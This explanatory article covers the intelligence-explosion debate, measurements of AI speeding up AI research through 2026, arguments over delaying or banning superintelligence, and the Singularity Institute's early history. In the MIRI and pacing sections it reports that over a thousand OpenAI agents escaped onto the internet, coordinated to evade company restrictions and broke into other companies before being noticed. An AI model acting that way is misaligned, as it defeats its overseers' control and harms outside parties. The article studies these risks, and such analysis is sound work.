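The "intelligence explosion" requires that *k* be well above one and that there be no long delays. In this scenario, the AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computers, and by the time these easy gains run out it is clever enough to design molecular machines and order the first parts by email. Yudkowsky expected high returns mainly because nobody has ever been able to reinvest in this way. People invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

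He returned to evolution for evidence. If better minds were exponentially harder to produce, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken something like ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. He admitted that this argument was "incredibly oversimplified". It is also based on what was difficult for natural selection, and engineers may find quite different things easy or hard.

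A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, cited computer chess as a reason to doubt Good's explosion, because chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. But the shape of the line depends on the unit. A lead of 100 rating points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither unit measures how good a chess program is at designing chess programs, which is what matters for a takeoff.

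### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops with different delays. In each, better AI improves something that makes AI better still. The paper's percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

| Loop | What AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
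|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | The design of better chips | Many months to refit factories and make the chips | About 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building and running the factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10⁵ using energy captured on Earth |

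The loops can also work together. Forethought gives software and chip technology combined a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops a 90 per cent chance. The software loop, which is the fastest, is thus the least likely to keep accelerating on its own. If it does, power would probably end up with whoever owns the best algorithms and the chips to run them. A takeoff that needs factories would involve many more countries and leave more time to respond.

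Whether a loop accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. If AIs do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software doubles how much they do per month, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. An *r* of 1.2 gives a *q* of 0.89, close to the second row of the earlier table. The results below assume that the first doubling takes three months and that *r* stays constant through forty doublings, about the trillionfold gain that Forethought thinks software could provide.

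| Doublings of output per doubling of input (*r*) | Time for forty doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 1,350 years |
| 0.9 | 65 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 2.3 years |

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-reinforcing process will usually either die out or run away, because a moderate course requires diminishing returns of just the right strength. The table supports this, at least for a single loop with a constant *r*. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 shortens the takeoff from 65 years to less than four. But estimates of *r* range from far below 0.9 to far above 1.1, so they don't show which kind of takeoff to expect.

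A constant *r* is also doubtful. Easy ideas may run out, and researchers need chips to test new ones. If AI labour multiplies while the supply of chips stays the same, experiments become the bottleneck. Training time also limits progress. If each new model brings one doubling and takes three months to train, forty doublings take ten years, however clever the researchers are. Companies can partly avoid this delay by fine-tuning, which takes much less time, or by packing several doublings into one model. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, a rapid burst of software progress fades after about a thousandfold gain, and slower growth follows as better chips and more factories arrive.

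### Faster progress since 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long the same tasks take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length used to double every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year instead of threefold.

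The timing of the first speed-up suggests that AI systems doing research did not cause it. Epoch AI found that it coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which companies trained with more reinforcement learning and gave more computing power to work through each problem. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not concentrated on those conditions. A new training method could easily produce this pattern, and in 2024 AI agents were still too weak to do much research.

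The blogger nostalgebraist applied the same reasoning to the later speed-up. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed only once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only once, in late 2025. If reasoning training explains OpenAI's speed-up, it may also explain Anthropic's a year later. A recursive process should produce repeated speed-ups, and a single one is not enough to show that this is happening, although the argument leaves open what will happen next.

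The most striking data came from OpenAI in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the training run, would suggest a slowdown.

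OpenAI thinks small differences in loss matter a great deal. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks AI may bring a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself as soon as 2027.

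The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier figure was so small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI had made most of its progress in that period after pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of chips available. That would produce a steep drop in loss without any research done by AI. If so, the drop should level off once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a recursive process would keep the loss falling.

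Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. The first speed-up would hardly have been visible from loss alone.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Yudkowsky's side better support. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. So most of the progress has come from the software loop, the fastest of Forethought's three. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If testing ideas takes so many chips, more thinking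 alone may not speed up progress proportionally.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but code is only one part of research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate that AI coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI cut that time to zero, the researcher would finish at most twice as many projects, however much code the agents wrote. One reader of Kwa's argument reported that his team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

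Surveying staff is no more reliable. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an employee survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such effects poorly.

METR then examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite unsure how to combine it. The public part includes a graph of Anthropic's capability scores in which the trend changes. Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points fit well with a one-time jump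 at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.6 times the earlier one. With so few points, it is hard to tell whether the effect from AI research is moderate or large.

The clearest evidence for Hanson's side comes from Google DeepMind. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that in October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

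A few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October finding unless the situation changed very quickly or he counted any use of AI in building AI as self-improvement. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements and because a company has little to gain from reporting that its tools have not made it faster.

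In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributing members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as that estimate and shouldn't count as separate evidence for the same conclusion.

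Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), are closer to Hanson. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. This matters for the software loop because it is easy to check whether a given program runs faster, but not whether a research direction is good. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools. An AI company can reorganise around its own models much faster, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow the takeoff.

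Revenue reflects some of that adoption. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Combined growth can speed up even when no company's growth does, because the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. For example, if one firm with revenue of 9 grows 3.5-fold a year and another with revenue of 1 grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd describes a similar situation, with OpenAI growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

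AI has probably made AI research somewhat faster, at least at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that each gain speeds up the next. Hanson has been right that progress would need vast amounts of content and that several competitors would stay close together. Yudkowsky correctly expected software to matter more than hardware, and machines to start taking over the research. World output still takes decades to double, so there is no sign yet of Hanson's next era in the economy. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff hasn't happened either, but he expected it only after AI could do the research with little human help, and as of October 2026 AI could not yet do that at Google DeepMind.

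### Measurements that would decide the question

The most useful figure would be *q*. A company could record how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and how many months each halving of that amount takes. A new training method or clearing a backlog of delayed work would shorten the interval once. If AI speeds up its own development, the intervals should keep getting shorter over several generations of models, and by more as AI does a larger share of the work. The record would have to cover both reinforcement learning and pretraining, since either can improve without the other.

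A long record wouldn't show what caused a change. To find the cause, a company could randomly assign research projects to teams with the newest AI and teams with an older one, give both the same number of chips, and compare how efficient their models are instead of how much code they write. It could also give some teams ten times as much AI labour without giving them more chips. If those teams achieved little more than the others, experiments would be the bottleneck, and the software loop would probably stall until chip production caught up.

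The NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a small public version of this test. An April 2026 study in METR's *Notes* sorts the improvements into those made by people and those made by AI agents. The task stays the same from one record to the next, so each gain is easy to measure, though a trick that works on a tiny model may fail on a large one. Standard tests of ability are becoming less useful for this purpose. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

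These figures would not settle whether one project can pull ahead of the rest. That depends on how many months separate the leading companies' best internal models, and on how long a rival takes to reproduce an advance. If the gap stays at a few weeks while all the companies speed up, the takeoff is spreading through an industry, as Hanson expected. If the gap widens with each generation of models, one company is pulling ahead, and outsiders could miss it while that company keeps its best models private.

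## Should superintelligence be hastened, delayed or stopped?

Yudkowsky began by trying to build superintelligence as soon as possible and now wants governments to forbid it. The dispute between these positions is partly about how many deaths a delay would cause or prevent, and partly about whether anyone could enforce a delay.

### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy argued for stopping in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines. These technologies might require little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industrial plant. Their products could also copy themselves, so a small group could do damage that only states could do before. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search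 for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and wanted inspections and a code of conduct for scientists like the oath doctors take.

The precedents for giving up a dangerous technology are mixed. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and most countries later joined a convention against them, but the Soviet Union signed it and still ran a huge secret programme.

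In the edition of his Principles revised a year after Joy's article, Yudkowsky compared suppressing technologies to trying "to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He thought the coercion needed for a long delay would make the outcome worse. He wrote that refusing to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War could have handed victory to Hitler.

If Joy is right to fear that one person with a computer could build a dangerous technology, the ban he proposes is badly needed but almost impossible to enforce. Whether a ban on superintelligence could be enforced therefore depends largely on how big a project it takes to build one.

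### What a year's delay costs the living

Yudkowsky's argument for haste rested on some 55 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone now alive. Suppose a superintelligence would either kill everyone or put an end to these deaths. Let *m* be the share of people who die in a year, *p* the chance that a superintelligence built now kills everyone, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay lowers that chance. Building now leaves an average share of 1 − *p* alive, and building a year later leaves (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*). Waiting saves more people if

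*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*).

When the danger is small, a year's delay has to remove about 0.7 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. The required reduction shrinks as the danger grows, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway. At a risk of 50 per cent, it is only about 0.35 points.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of lives. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die before long without a risky operation. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk that everyone dies. This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If a superintelligence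 added only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third.

The figure of 97 per cent compares launching now with never launching. In his later models, Bostrom considers how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. He finds that people should launch immediately or within months if the initial risk is low. Higher risks justify longer waits, but usually less than ten years. The wait is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now.

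These models use a constant death rate before superintelligence. To give people an average of 40 more years, that rate has to be 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the share of humanity that actually dies each year. Most real deaths come late in life, so fewer people would die during a short delay than a model with that rate would count. Using a lower rate can reverse the answer. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of research removes a tenth of what is left. By the rule above, it is better to launch at once if the death rate is 2.5 per cent, but to wait about eleven years if it is 0.7 per cent. The best wait may be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age.

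Averages also hide a conflict between the interests of old and young people. If a superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with nine years left would gain life expectancy at any risk of death below 69 per cent, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22 per cent. A heart patient also consents to the risk of his own operation, but the builders of a superintelligence would impose its risk on everyone, including people who had not consented.

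A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected on LessWrong that a sum of people's own life-years leaves out their wish for their children to live happily and for the world not to end. Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes and said he did not endorse his calculation as the whole truth. Haggstrom was harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he read the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading is a little unfair, because years of delay are optimal in the paper's models when the danger is high.

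### People who don't exist yet

None of these sums includes people born later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to include them all. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

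Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should try above all to reduce existential risk, even if this causes delay. He defined existential risk as the risk of an event that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years of delay.

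| Who counts | Loss from a year's delay | Cut in risk that makes the delay worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, if the risk is 10% | 0.7% of them | 0.6 percentage points |
| People now alive, if the risk is 90% | 0.7% of them | 0.07 percentage points |
| Everyone who might ever live, over a billion years | A billionth of the future | A ten-millionth of a percentage point |

Many people reject the last row because they don't think that failing to create someone is a loss to anyone. Bostrom allowed for this view in the same paper, writing that someone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed, because those people have to survive long enough to benefit. So his 2026 paper develops an idea he already had and isn't a change of mind.

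Another objection is that the numbers are too big to be useful. If a billionth of the future outweighs 55 million deaths, then a tiny chance of preventing extinction could justify almost any hardship today, and nobody can estimate risks that precisely. Bostrom's argument puts safety before speed, so it supports delay only if delay lowers the risk. If a year of waiting made a nuclear war or a reckless secret project even slightly more likely, the same calculation could count against waiting. A permanent ban might itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

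In practice, the two ways of counting differ less than the table suggests. Waiting is better under both if a year of research would lower the risk by a full percentage point. They give different answers when research lowers the risk more slowly than that, and how quickly the risk falls depends on facts about AI rather than on ethics.

### MIRI's campaign for a halt

MIRI thinks disaster is close to certain with present methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. If the risk is 95 per cent, a year's delay has to lower it by only about 0.04 percentage points to save more of the people now alive. Yudkowsky could therefore switch from favouring haste to favouring delay without caring any less about his grandparents or the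 living in general, because his estimate of the danger had changed.

MIRI began to expand its communications team in 2024 and started a programme on how governments could control AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Bostrom summarises their demand as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help to manage its arrival. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Gioino (2026) reported that he has not paid into his pension for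 a decade.

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and forbids dangerous research, but people would keep the safe applications they already have. The two countries don't trust each other, so much of the draft covers how to verify compliance. Scher and his colleagues think that the limits would work if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI could weaken them. They admit that the political will does not yet exist. In *Announcing* (June 2026), MIRI says that a halt is the only scenario it studied that does not carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

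*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book came out. It describes how AI agents at OpenAI got loose on the internet and by July were breaking into other companies. These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but they don't show that a more capable system would kill everyone. That claim still depends on the arguments about such a system's goals.

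MIRI started an advertising campaign in November 2026, with a video meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a sympathetic forum user, complained that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would cause extinction, and so mainly persuades people that extinction is bad.

### What is left of the old objections

MIRI now proposes the kind of measure that Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression ruled out.

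| Yudkowsky's objection, 2000–2001 | MIRI's present position | What is left of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| A ban in the democracies leaves the work to rogue states | The United States and China should lead a coalition | Countries that stay outside, and leaders who still see a prize to win |
| The work will go on in secret | Inspectors can check large training runs | Smaller projects can do more as algorithms improve |
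| Restrictions spread to other technologies | People should keep the AI that is already safe | A good deal, since legislators may go further |
| Nobody knows enough to choose what to suppress | Nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone | Little, if governments can lift the halt later |
| Delay condemns living people to die of old age | Superintelligence would kill them sooner | It holds only if the risk is small or delay does not reduce it |

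The objection about rogue states rested on a comparison with Hitler and the bomb, which works only if the weapon serves its owner. On MIRI's present view, a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so a government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating. But this reply holds only if governments accept that view. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A leader who believes that has good reason to cheat and to expect other governments to do the same.

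Secret work is harder than it seemed in 2000, when Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a laboratory in the basement. Training a leading model now takes many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, which gives inspectors something to look for. But better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress, so a limit on computing power that stops dangerous projects this year may not stop them in a few years. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well, although research is much harder to inspect because people can develop new ideas without a data centre. The draft's restrictions on research come closest to the coercion that Yudkowsky once thought would do more harm than good.

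MIRI has a fair answer to the worry about small rogue states, only a temporary one to the worry about secret work, and none yet to the worry about a great power that wants to win.

### Accelerationists and successors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on social media in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". He and his allies think that open competition produces more knowledge and wealth than any planner could, and that attempts to slow AI will leave governments and a few large companies in control of it. Some also argue, as Yudkowsky once did, that delay kills people whom AI could have saved.

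That last argument fails the same test if a year's delay would remove much of the danger. The argument about power is better, since a bad government could abuse an authority powerful enough to stop every large training run on Earth. But open competition offers no protection when one competitor's accident can kill everyone. If each of twenty independent developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing such an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be about 18 per cent.

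A few people would accept or even welcome humanity's replacement by machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. They can point out that parents expect their children to outlive them. If the machines were wiser and happier than people, preferring humans might be mere prejudice. This view also changes the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*, because a galaxy full of flourishing machines would not be empty.

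But children don't usually kill their parents, and the people alive at the time would have no say. The view also requires machines that have experiences and care about something worthwhile. A superintelligence that filled space with paperclips would disappoint Sutton as much as anyone. Someone who wants a worthy successor therefore has to know how to give a machine good goals, which requires much of the research that MIRI wants time for.

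### Pacing

Some people want to slow AI down in a controlled way rather than hasten or stop it. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late pause lets researchers study the system they are worried about instead of guessing at its design.

In early 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both backed a slowdown on the condition that others join, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei later wrote an essay listing five things he thinks AI legislation should include. Requiring others to join is reasonable, because a company that pauses alone gains only as much time as its lead over its rivals.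 But if every company waits for the others, none slows down, so someone outside the industry has to coordinate them.

There may be little time to pause AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, also thinks that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or aggressive pacing within a year. He would focus on the AI companies and California, and expects little from the federal government without an incident about ten times as severe as any so far.

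A late pause also depends on someone noticing when to begin it. In July 2026 the public learned that more than a thousand agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet on their own and worked together to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Such a delay would hardly matter in a takeoff that lasted years, but a takeoff that lasted days would be over before anyone noticed it. A pause that starts early wastes some time but doesn't rely on good timing, which is a strong point in MIRI's favour.

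### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

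*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers much more than minds far beyond human ability. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also forbids systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a libertarian critique, points out that the sponsors say current models can already automate such research. On that reading, the leading companies' present models would be illegal. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and its supporters may well want to stop some current models. Still, the bill's breadth gives some support to Yudkowsky's old warning about how far such laws would reach.

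His warning about rogue states also applies more strongly to this bill than to MIRI's draft agreement. The bill would bind American companies first and direct the government to seek international agreements, while MIRI's plan begins with a coalition that includes China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement.

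The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, which had no legal effect because only the president can do that (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But Trump has condemned what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

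Casar also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Good described in 1965, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses the term once and doesn't define it, so to write the new one Casar would have to decide how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

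## How the Singularity Institute worked, 2000 to 2013

Until 2004 the Singularity Institute was little more than Yudkowsky, a few volunteers and Brian Atkins's money. Over the next eight years it gained richer donors, a conference and a popular website. In May 2012 a charity evaluator published a long argument against funding it. By the following February the institute had been renamed MIRI and had given up much of its public work. It now drafts treaties and pays for advertising campaigns.

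### Staff and donors

Yudkowsky's co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, were internet entrepreneurs. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, found that it paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and put him on a salary only in 2006. According to the filings, no public donations funded these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer of the charity.

In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Tyler Emerson's appointment as director to March 2004. The institute ended that year with about $32,000. In *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin he sent out every two months, Emerson (2004) described the institute as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research".

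The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and within a year it had a major donor there. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, Peter Thiel matched donations up to a total of $100,000, about three times what the institute had held at the end of 2004. He also joined its board of advisors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. *SIAI* expresses surprise at how much the institute depended on a few rich donors instead of many small ones.

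Emerson left in early 2009. Michael Vassar became president that February and stayed until 2012, when he left to co-found a medical company. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November.

Another matching campaign ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who later co-founded a software company, matched donations dollar for dollar up to $125,000. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both men and Thiel's foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000 each since 2000.

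Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, interviewed the staff in February 2011. His notes (Karnofsky, 2011) list four full-time employees and their salaries: about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. The staff estimated that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The tax filing for 2010 shows a higher figure. The table gives the figures for 2010 to 2013 from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

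| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 915,000 | 946,000 | 1,634,000 | 1,722,000 |
| Donations | 756,000 | 664,000 | 1,006,000 | 1,329,000 |
| Programmes, mainly the Singularity Summit | 159,000 | 282,000 | 295,000 | 1,000 |
| Sales of assets | 0 | 0 | 332,000 | 366,000 |
| Total spending | 645,000 | 956,000 | 1,314,000 | 702,000 |
| Salaries and wages | 201,000 | 321,000 | 428,000 | 301,000 |

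Donations fell by 12 per cent in 2011 while spending rose by almost half, so the institute needed its conference income to come close to breaking even.

### The theft

In November 2009 the institute discovered that $118,803 was missing, equivalent to 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget for the year. Willey, who had started as an intern in September, noticed the discrepancies and became chief compliance officer in December. Muehlhauser later said that two former employees had stolen the money. In 2012 the institute won judgments against both for the full amount, but by the middle of that year it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

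The board reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Yudkowsky explained that the board wanted no secrets that others could expose and felt it owed donors honesty. He had also read that a typical embezzler robs several charities before one of them goes to the authorities.

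Willey consolidated the bank accounts, and three or four people began to check them regularly. The institute had recently passed a tax audit, but no independent accountant had audited its books, which alarmed an accounting student who heard about the case. Muehlhauser answered that the institute first needed a bookkeeper to put the books in order. Independent accountants have reviewed its finances for every year since 2012 and have carried out full audits since 2016.

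### The Summit, the websites and the visitors

The institute founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel.

| Date | Place | |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | One day, free of charge |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Cost about $102,000 |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | First with an entrance fee and sponsors |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Larger than in 2008 |
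| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | First to make a surplus |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Talks went on a new YouTube channel |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Last one the institute ran |

By 2011 the Singularity Summit attracted about 1,000 people a year, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The speakers included the AI researcher Peter Norvig, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Stephen Wolfram, who created the program Mathematica. The Summit also led a few academics to work on the institute's questions. Steve Omohundro spoke in 2007 about how self-improving machines would behave, and the following year he published *The Basic AI Drives*, which the institute often cited. Speakers did not necessarily support the institute's approach. Kurzweil, for example, still trusted open markets more than Friendly AI.

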